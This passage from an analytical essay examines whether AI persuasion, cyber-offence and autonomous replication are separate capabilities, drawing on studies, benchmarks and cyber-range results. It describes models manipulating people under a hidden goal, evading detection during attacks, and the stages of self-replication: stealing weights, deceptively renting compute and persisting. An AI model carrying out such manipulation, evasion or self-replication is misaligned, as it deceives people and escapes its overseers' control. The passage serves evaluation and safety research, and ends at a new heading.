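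If the two groups' average ratings end at 60 and 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50, so this doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. The control group is necessary because people's ratings drift even when nobody argues with them. To compare a model with human persuaders, researchers randomly assign a third group to talk to a person instead.

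### Scale, post-training and prompting

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study. AISI ran it with several universities. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the strongest of early 2025 but are now well out of date. On average, conversations lasted nine minutes and had an effect of 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

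The researchers changed one feature of the models at a time where they could. They measured scale by the computing power used in pretraining. They also tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. For one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For the other, they trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one.

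| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the computing power, identical post-training | 1.83 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model, open Llama models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, Llama models | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
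| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power added only 1.59 points to the persuasive effect, so a developer would need about 160 times the computing power to gain the 3.5 points that separated the two versions of GPT-4o. Among commercial models alone, scale had no reliable benefit. The newer GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although the latter two probably used several times as much computing power.

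The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies as prompts. The one that asked for facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Some techniques from political campaigning, such as recasting an argument in terms of different moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less truthful. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Its accuracy was also about 13 percentage points lower than the older version's.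 The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model runs out of good claims when it produces many of them. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive choices they tested would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, almost 30% of them inaccurate.

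Persuasiveness and accuracy could also change separately. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims about 5 points more accurate but hardly affected how persuasive they were.

### How far training separates persuasion from general ability

The best evidence for separability comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The reward model raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used roughly 50 times as much computing power. Nothing in this procedure would have improved Llama's mathematics or hacking. Persuasion therefore seems partly separable by training, and a propagandist who can't afford a large model could benefit.

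The result is weaker than it first appears, however. Fine-tuning in the usual sense, which changes the model's own weights, had produced no reliable gain, although Kobi Hackenburg, the study's joint lead author, told the University of Oxford (2025) that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The gain came from letting a version of GPT-4o choose among the small model's replies, so the more persuasive system included a large commercial model. The small model could also already write the replies that GPT-4o chose, so the method brought out an existing ability rather than adding a new one.

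The 3.5-point gap between the versions of GPT-4o is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed and the update may have improved the model in many other ways. The gap shows that post-training matters more than size, but not that post-training improved persuasion without improving other capabilities.

Defenders of a shared core offer another explanation, that persuasive models supply more information. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions and 75% among commercial models. Any capable model routinely finds relevant facts and fits them to an argument for its users. On this view, a model becomes more persuasive as a by-product of becoming more capable in general, and post-training helps mainly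 by making it use information it has already learned.

However, the number of claims explains only a small part of the reward model's success. With the reward model, the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points they gained. The reward model may have picked better claims, a better tone, or something else people find convincing, so some of the gain could come from a skill specific to persuasion.

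An earlier paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), tested written messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. It may be that a model needs some general ability to argue at all, but that further ability adds less to its persuasiveness.

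If information is the main source of persuasive power, persuasion will be much easier to add than to remove. A developer can train a model to refuse to write propaganda, but a model that could no longer assemble evidence for a conclusion would also be useless for most honest work.

### Newer models against expert humans

Models from 2026 are more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people talk to either a human persuader or one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000.

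The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2. In the experiments with debaters and members of the public, the models' average effect was 13.9 points, and the best individual human's was an estimated 9.9. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but these debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

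The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the models to roughly human speed and length. In ordinary use, the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits cut the number of claims the models made from about 37 per conversation to 12. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no remaining difference between people and unrestricted models. The models' superhuman results therefore owe a great deal to fast writing, which does not require better reasoning or a special talent for persuasion. Speed does not explain all of their ability, however, because even the slowed models matched elite debaters.

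*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans and measured the change in the share of people who took the model's side. In the second experiment, from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted that share by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The models ranked in the same order on immigration and the minimum wage, which suggests that persuasive ability carries over from one political topic to another.

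The models' ranking changed with the prompt, however. When told only to persuade, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 17.4. When they were prompted to use information, GPT-5's effect fell to 11.0 and Claude's rose to 20.3. The 3-point gap under the first prompt could be chance, but GPT-5's fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that more information always persuades. A tester who used only one of these prompts could misjudge which model was more dangerous.

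Grok 4 came last in persuasion, although its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge and reasoning. This hints that a model can be stronger than its competitors in general ability but weaker in persuasion. Confirming such a reversal would rule out a single ability underlying both, but Chen and colleagues did not give the competing models a common test of general ability.

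### The limit set by the audience

A persuasion score also has a ceiling that the model cannot raise. Someone who already rates a statement at 90 can move up by only 10 points, and some people will not move whatever they hear. Suppose that 30% of participants are willing to change their minds, and that each of them would move by 40 points if convinced. The largest possible effect is then:

0.30 × 40 = 12 points

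A model that convinces three-quarters of the willing participants scores 9, and one that convinces 95% of them scores 11.4. The second model fails a fifth as often but scores only 2.4 points higher. A flat curve could therefore mean that few willing participants are left to convince, even while the models continue to improve. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, citing influential theories of communication that suggest hard limits to how far people can be persuaded.

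The ceiling on how far an audience will move cannot explain everything in their data. Grok-3 scored below the newer GPT-4o with the same kind of audience, so something about the model kept it below that ceiling. But a ceiling would still shrink the differences between the best models and make persuasion look less closely tied to general ability than it is. Comparing persuasion with hacking is especially risky, because a hacking test can always include harder targets.

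Chatbots can change political views less outside experiments, because most people seldom discuss politics with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 Americans to use a chatbot running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The chatbot quietly argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. After eight weeks, the group's opinions had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study and shifted by 0.36 standard deviations.

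Four in ten people in the first group never saw the argument. This only partly explains the weak result, because the estimated effect on those who did see it was still just 0.068. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. People in that group were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. In a separate test, one direct conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 on the same subject shifted opinions by about 0.8 standard deviations, which shows that the model was able to persuade people.

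These results are reassuring about one kind of secret influence, but they mostly concern how much opportunity the model had to persuade people. A company or government that found a way to hold people's attention could get much larger effects from the same model. Even the small covert effect might matter in a close election.

### Actions and harmful manipulation

Changing people's opinions may be partly separable from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models encourage British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, prompting the model to give information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

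Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the effects on opinions and on signing had a correlation of 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could easily be as high as 0.5. A weak correlation is plausible, though, because opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A single persuasion score could therefore miss a model that was ordinary at changing minds but very good at mobilising supporters.

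Safety researchers often worry more about manipulation than about persuasion in general. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. One group talked to a model explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics. A second talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third read cards that favoured one option.

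In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% when it did not. Appeals to fear were among the most common. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did. The more manipulative version was not reliably more effective than the other, though it did have an advantage on some measures in finance and health. A safety test that only counts manipulative phrases could therefore be misleading about the danger, because it measures how often a model manipulates but not how well it succeeds.

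Participants in India also usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. The model was the same in every country, so some of the unevenness in its results came from the participants and the versions of the task they received.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Developers have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the dangers they track. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's danger thresholds, had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

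The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk is "net new" if nobody could have caused the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021. It is "instantaneous or irremediable" if people would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it.

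Persuasion fits some of these criteria badly. Propaganda is old, and its harms usually build up slowly, through many people's decisions. In the contest between models and human experts, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. However, the trials show that persuasion can be measured, and a vote cast during the first few days cannot be taken back after the effect fades. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

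Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as a key risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control.

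## Cyber offence and its subtasks

Hacking is easier to score than persuasion, and testers can separately score the different kinds of work it involves, so it is a good place to check the argument for separability. If uneven results across biology, persuasion and hacking show that these are distinct skills, then uneven results across the parts of an attack should show that hacking is itself several distinct skills.

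### The parts of an attack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) called existing tests of AI hacking ad hoc and proposed examining every phase of the attack chain. A simple version of that chain has five kinds of work, plus the job of joining them.

| Part | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Map the target and learn what software it runs |
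| Vulnerability discovery | Find a security flaw in that software |
| Exploit development | Turn the flaw into a working attack |
| Movement through the network | Get from the first machine to the ones that matter |
| Evasion | Avoid setting off alarms or attracting the defenders' attention |
| Chaining | Do the other parts in a sensible order and recover when one fails |

Tests divide the work somewhat differently. Irregular, the security company that tests OpenAI's models, puts discovery and exploit development in one category, and mapping a network and attacking it in another. Many exploit benchmarks give the model a description of the flaw, so they don't test discovery. Tests rarely score reconnaissance separately, although Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* judged that model competent at it.

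*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which has more than 10,000 test items, finds that a model can learn a lot about cybersecurity in pretraining without being able to attack or defend a system.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had offered to selected organisations in April. It fitted a straight line to models' progress since early 2025 on its index of cyber benchmarks. Mythos Preview reached the level the line predicted for about seven months later, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

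Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, so Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill. This does not show that the skill is separate from others. The index compares a model only with the trend in hacking, and Mythos Preview might have been just as far ahead of the trend in everything else because of one general improvement. The index also includes capture-the-flag puzzles, whole simulated attacks and one test of cyber defence, and any differences between them are not visible in its single score.

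Models' ability to find flaws is harder to judge, because the best models were already close to the top of every benchmark for finding flaws in source code when Epoch AI wrote its review. Epoch AI therefore looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found as many flaws with the same budget.

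Curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, is a more informative case because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at discovery. It could also mean there was little left to find. If curl had 20 flaws and the earlier tools had found 19, even a perfect tool could have found only one more.

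Discovery and exploit development also support each other. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it can confirm a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. Removing a model's ability to write exploits would therefore probably make it less useful for discovery too, because people would have to check more of the suspected flaws themselves.

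Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, argues that much of the work of finding security flaws no longer needs a leading model. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he founded AISLE, a company that looks for flaws with a mixture of models. He gave eight cheaper models the part of the FreeBSD operating system that contained a flaw Anthropic had showcased, and all eight spotted the flaw. A security expert quoted in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) similarly thought most companies could start looking for flaws with the cheaper models they already had.

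A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that spotting a flaw in a few lines of code is different from finding those lines among a million. Fort accepts that the experiment did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own. When he later gave six of the models the repaired code, three times each, 12 of the 18 answers still reported a flaw. The models could recognise a real flaw when shown where to look, but most could not reliably tell when there was none.

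Exploit development clearly improved with Mythos Preview, but nobody has shown that discovery did not improve too, so the evidence for a split between the two skills is incomplete. The same doubt applies to the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz.

### Irregular's results by subtask

Irregular has run the same kinds of tests on several OpenAI models. Its "Atomic" challenges are short tasks with a single objective, and it sorts 22 of them into three categories. Its CyScenarioBench suite contains long attacks with many stages. The table combines figures from three Irregular reports: *Model Evaluation*, the report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Sol appears twice because the two later reports give different scores for it.

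| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion | Long scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later report | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

Evasion is the exception. Between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, success on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws rose from about 80% to 100%, and success on long scenarios rose from nothing to 59%. Success at evasion stayed close to half. (On the short tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's first report puts it slightly behind GPT-5.5 in two categories and slightly ahead in evasion, but these differences are smaller than those between Sol's own two sets of scores.)

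Sol may be better than Astra at some evasion challenges, although Astra was much better at long attacks. In the first report, Sol solved all 22 short challenges at least once, whereas Astra solved only 20. Astra had a perfect record in the other two categories, so the two challenges it never solved must both have been about evasion. If Irregular used the same 22 challenges each time, Sol sometimes solved two evasion challenges that Astra always failed. Two challenges are too few to rule out chance, especially if Sol solved them only once or twice.

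Evasion scores may not have improved because evasion is a distinct skill that OpenAI's training did not cover. Writing and debugging ordinary software gives a model a lot of practice that would help with exploits, but presumably almost none at avoiding detection. Simulated attacks may not teach evasion either. AISI's early ranges, for instance, had no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. But the flat scores could also result from the test's design. Its 22 challenges cover three categories, so probably fewer than ten test evasion, and a few unusually hard or unpredictable ones could keep the average near half.

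Irregular's third suite, FrontierCyber, is the set of 226 challenges described earlier. The targets are real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Irregular sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be. The last column gives Astra's odds of success divided by Sol's.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
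| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

Sol did about as well on the Hard challenges as on the Easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what was difficult for it. If one ability explained all the results, and the first three groups were equally difficult for Sol, they should have been equally difficult for Astra too. But Astra did about twice as well on the Easy group as on the Medium one.

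The challenges within a group surely differ in difficulty, so this is not good evidence against a single ability. Suppose 15% of the Medium challenges are simple and most others are far beyond both models, while most of the Easy challenges are only slightly beyond Sol. A general improvement would then raise the Easy score much more than the Medium score. Irregular would need to publish results for individual challenges to show which explanation is right.

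### Whole attacks on simulated networks

AISI's tests show a gap between models' performance on single tasks and on complete attacks, which later narrowed. No model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Models began to solve such tasks over the following months, but none finished either of AISI's two cyber ranges that year.

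The first range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of the expert-level single tasks.

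The model failed on the second range, "Cooling Tower", which covers the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI found that it had got stuck on the ordinary computers that came before those systems, so its low score doesn't measure the industrial skill that the range was designed to test.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. By then both models had almost perfect scores on AISI's longest single tasks, which would each take a human expert at least eight hours, but they still failed many of their attempts at a whole network.

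AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no route that the designers deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

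These results cover some parts of an attack better than others. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that a network configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, so the results provide less evidence than AISI intended about breaking in from outside. The range's machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. The models therefore had little need to evade detection, the one skill at which Irregular had found no progress. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI will give the next version two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, to test breaking in separately from moving around. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests also include active defenders.

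It is also hard to tell from a failed range which skill the model lacked. A model that can do only 31 of a range's 32 steps will fail every time. Sol's failures on "Zero Energy" might mean it was worse than Astra at everything, or only that it could not do the original research that one stage required. AISI adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Counting completed steps, as AISI did on "The Last Ones", gives a better idea of where a model stops.

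### Is chaining a skill of its own?

Irregular calls the difference between a model's performance on single tasks and on whole attacks a "composition gap". GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded at about 80% of the short tasks on networks and software flaws but did not finish one long scenario. According to Irregular, the model knew the techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt them as the attack went on.

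Simple arithmetic can produce the same gap without any separate skill of chaining. Suppose that an attack has n steps, that the model succeeds at each with probability p, and that one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing the attack is:

P = pⁿ

For an attack with 32 steps, like "The Last Ones", the formula gives these results.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
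| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A rise from 90% to 99% in a model's success rate on single tasks can turn almost certain failure on a long chain of tasks into probable success. If models solve expert tasks but fail cyber ranges one year, then solve both the next, they may simply have become more reliable at every step.

However, the formula leaves out recovery from mistakes. Suppose that two models each succeed at 90% of steps on the first try, but one always notices a failure and retries once, with the same chance of success. The model that retries gets through 99% of steps (1 − 0.1²) and completes the attack 72% of the time, while the other completes it 3% of the time. A test that allowed one try at each task would give them the same score. Noticing and repairing mistakes could therefore be an ability that short tests miss.

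The open model GLM-5.2 might be an example. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it had about as much technical depth on short tasks as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it solved none of the long scenarios, and the other three models did better on them. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploit and then lost its way. Irregular also found it less reliable than the others, which may explain the gap, since the table shows that a little unreliability can greatly reduce success over a long attack. A more convincing case would need a second model that was worse than GLM-5.2 at short tasks and better at long ones.

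If the ability to chain steps is a separate ability, it may not be specific to hacking. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes how the company built its scenarios, argues that orchestration distinguishes real operational ability from technical knowledge. Some of its examples are specific to hacking, such as working out which passwords open which machines and deciding when an action might alert the defenders. But the failures Irregular records are wrong choices between branches, plans that lead nowhere, poor troubleshooting and a gradual loss of context, any of which could also ruin a long programming project or a piece of research.

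AISI's figures on task length fit the idea of a general ability to do long tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for ordinary software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. Zhu's analysis also fits the idea of a general ability, since multi-step benchmarks did not form a separate factor. But companies have invested heavily in both coding and security, which could produce similar rates of progress even if the two skills are unrelated.

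A better test would compare two models that do equally well on short hacking tasks but differ in how long a harmless software project they can complete. If the model that completes longer projects also gets further through a cyber range, chaining is probably a general ability, and developers could not remove it without making the model worse at most of the work customers pay for.

Attackers do not always need a model that can chain steps, because they can chain the steps themselves. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* discusses GTG-1002, a real attack campaign in which AI did much of the work under human direction. Irregular thought at the time that models were useful for tactics but lacked the coherence to run a whole campaign. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a later intrusion in which a group of AI agents operated on their own for several days.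 Another model can also help. RAND observed one model saving time and money by continuing from another model's progress.

### How far the division goes

Comparisons between Sol and Astra show how the argument from unevenness can be taken too far. The earlier comparison of domains showed that Astra was far better than Sol at FrontierCyber but no better on most biology tests, which is some evidence that hacking and biology are distinct skills. By the same reasoning, evasion would be distinct from the rest of hacking. Sorting tests by how much Astra improved on Sol would group evasion (51% to 52%) with knowledge of human pathogens (66.5% to 65.9%) rather than with exploit development.

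Performance is also uneven within exploit development. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model scored 100% on the benchmark ExploitBench, 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym. These gaps don't show that exploiting old flaws and exploiting new ones are separate skills, since the older flaws may have been easier or more familiar. The benchmarks' scales also differ. Epoch AI reports an estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws in ExploitGym allow the kind of takeover that earns a point. If OpenAI used the full set, Astra exploited roughly 65% of the flaws that it could have exploited (42.4/0.65).

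Fort's experiments divide cyber offence further. Besides the FreeBSD flaw, he tested models on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, and on a short program that looks unsafe but is harmless. Of two open models from OpenAI, the larger, GPT-OSS-120b, fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, which GPT-OSS-20b missed, but only the smaller model correctly identified the program as harmless. Fort concludes that no model is best at security in general.

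This result may not show that finding flaws and recognising safe code are separate skills, because the two models also reversed their order between two tests of recognising safe code. On the second of these, the repaired FreeBSD code, the larger model was right three times out of three and the smaller one was wrong every time. If every reversal showed a separate skill, recognising one safe piece of code would be a different skill from recognising another.

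At the end of this process, every task has its own skill. The claim that dangerous capabilities are distinct would then be true but useless, because testers could not use a model's score on one attack to predict how it would do on another. A developer could no longer take a low cyber-offence score as reassurance about cyber-offence in general, which was one of the main benefits separability seemed to offer.

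A defender of separability can reply that some of these differences are noise. Fort's comparisons use a few pieces of code and very few runs, while the gap between Sol and Astra on FrontierCyber was measured on 226 challenges. Accepting large, well-measured divisions and ignoring small ones is reasonable, and it deals with the differences between individual pieces of code. But it does not settle where to separate the larger groups, because Astra's progress varied about as much within hacking as between hacking and biology.

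The defender therefore needs a reason other than unevenness to stop at one level. One option is prediction, which would make cyber-offence a useful category if results on some hacking tasks predict results on others better than equally varied results from outside hacking do. Epoch AI's general benchmarks pass this test by a modest margin. Scores correlate somewhat more strongly within a category than between categories, which suggests that the boundaries are real but a matter of degree.

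Training experiments are a stricter test, because they show what changes when a developer trains a model on one group of tasks. If training on exploit development improved vulnerability discovery and network attacks but left performance on biology tasks unchanged, a developer would have good reason to treat hacking as a single capability. The same experiment might show that some of the usual boundaries between capabilities are wrong. Evasion might need its own training, and chaining might improve as much from building ordinary software as from practising attacks.

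## Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human control, which Shevlane and colleagues called self-proliferation. It combines hacking with work from quite different fields, whereas a whole cyber attack combines several kinds of hacking. If it succeeded, switching off one machine would not stop it. METR tested agents for this ability as early as 2023, using models that are now many generations old.

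### The four stages

RepliBench, a benchmark that AISI published in 2025, covers four stages of replication. The last column of the table lists the abilities each stage seems to need.

| Stage | What the model has to do | Abilities involved |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get a copy of its own weights | Hacking, if the developer keeps the weights secret |
| Obtaining computing power | Raise money, pass identity checks and rent servers, or take over someone else's | Purchasing, deception, hacking |
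| Copying | Move the weights to the new machine, install the software they need and start the model | Ordinary software work |
| Persisting | Keep access to the machine over time | Long-range planning, evasion, software work |

Few of these abilities are useful only for replication. Companies pay for models that can buy computing power or install software on a remote server. The difficulty of a stage also depends on the model's circumstances. The first stage, obtaining the weights, is very easy for an open model because anyone can download them, whereas Claude or GPT would have to steal its weights from its developer.

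AISI has tracked models' progress on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to copy themselves and persist. AISI thought these models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because its tasks are simplified and a real attempt would mean doing them all in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

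### The weakest link

A score of 60% doesn't mean that a model would replicate in 60% of attempts, because RepliBench tests each task separately. Suppose that a model succeeds at the four stages 90%, 90%, 50% and 30% of the time. Its average is 65%, close to the best models' scores in 2025. If the stages are independent, so that success at one does not affect the chance of success at another, the model completes all four with a probability of:

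0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.12

Raising the last stage to 90% would triple this to about 36%, while making the first two stages perfect would raise it only to 15%. A developer could therefore report progress on half the stages when the overall danger has hardly changed, or on just one stage when it has increased a lot.

Replication scores also depend on how testers count successes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. But that score is pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts would score about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

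Real stages are unlikely to be independent. A model that works carefully at one stage probably works carefully at the next, and a neglected computer may be easy both to break into and to stay on. If the failures at different stages overlap as much as possible, the model replicates as often as it passes its weakest stage, which is 30% of the time. If they overlap as little as possible, it never replicates, because the four failure rates (10%, 10%, 50% and 70%) add up to more than 100% and every attempt can fail somewhere. Given these stage scores, the overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 30%. With the last stage at 90%, the range is 20% to 50%.

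Retries improve the odds here, as they do in long cyber attacks. With k independent tries, a model gets through a stage with a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is its chance on a single try. For the original four stages, the results are:

| Tries allowed at each stage | Chance of completing all four |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 81% |

A second try at every stage helps about as much as raising the success rate of the weakest stage from 30% to 90%. But a second try is not always possible or useful. A cloud provider that notices a false identity may close the account, and a model that lacks necessary knowledge may fail the same way every time.

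A system that copies itself can also spread with a low success rate. The number of copies tends to grow if each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. Nine attempts per copy are enough if 12% of attempts succeed (9 × 0.12 ≈ 1.1), and three are enough if 36% succeed.

### Tests of the whole process

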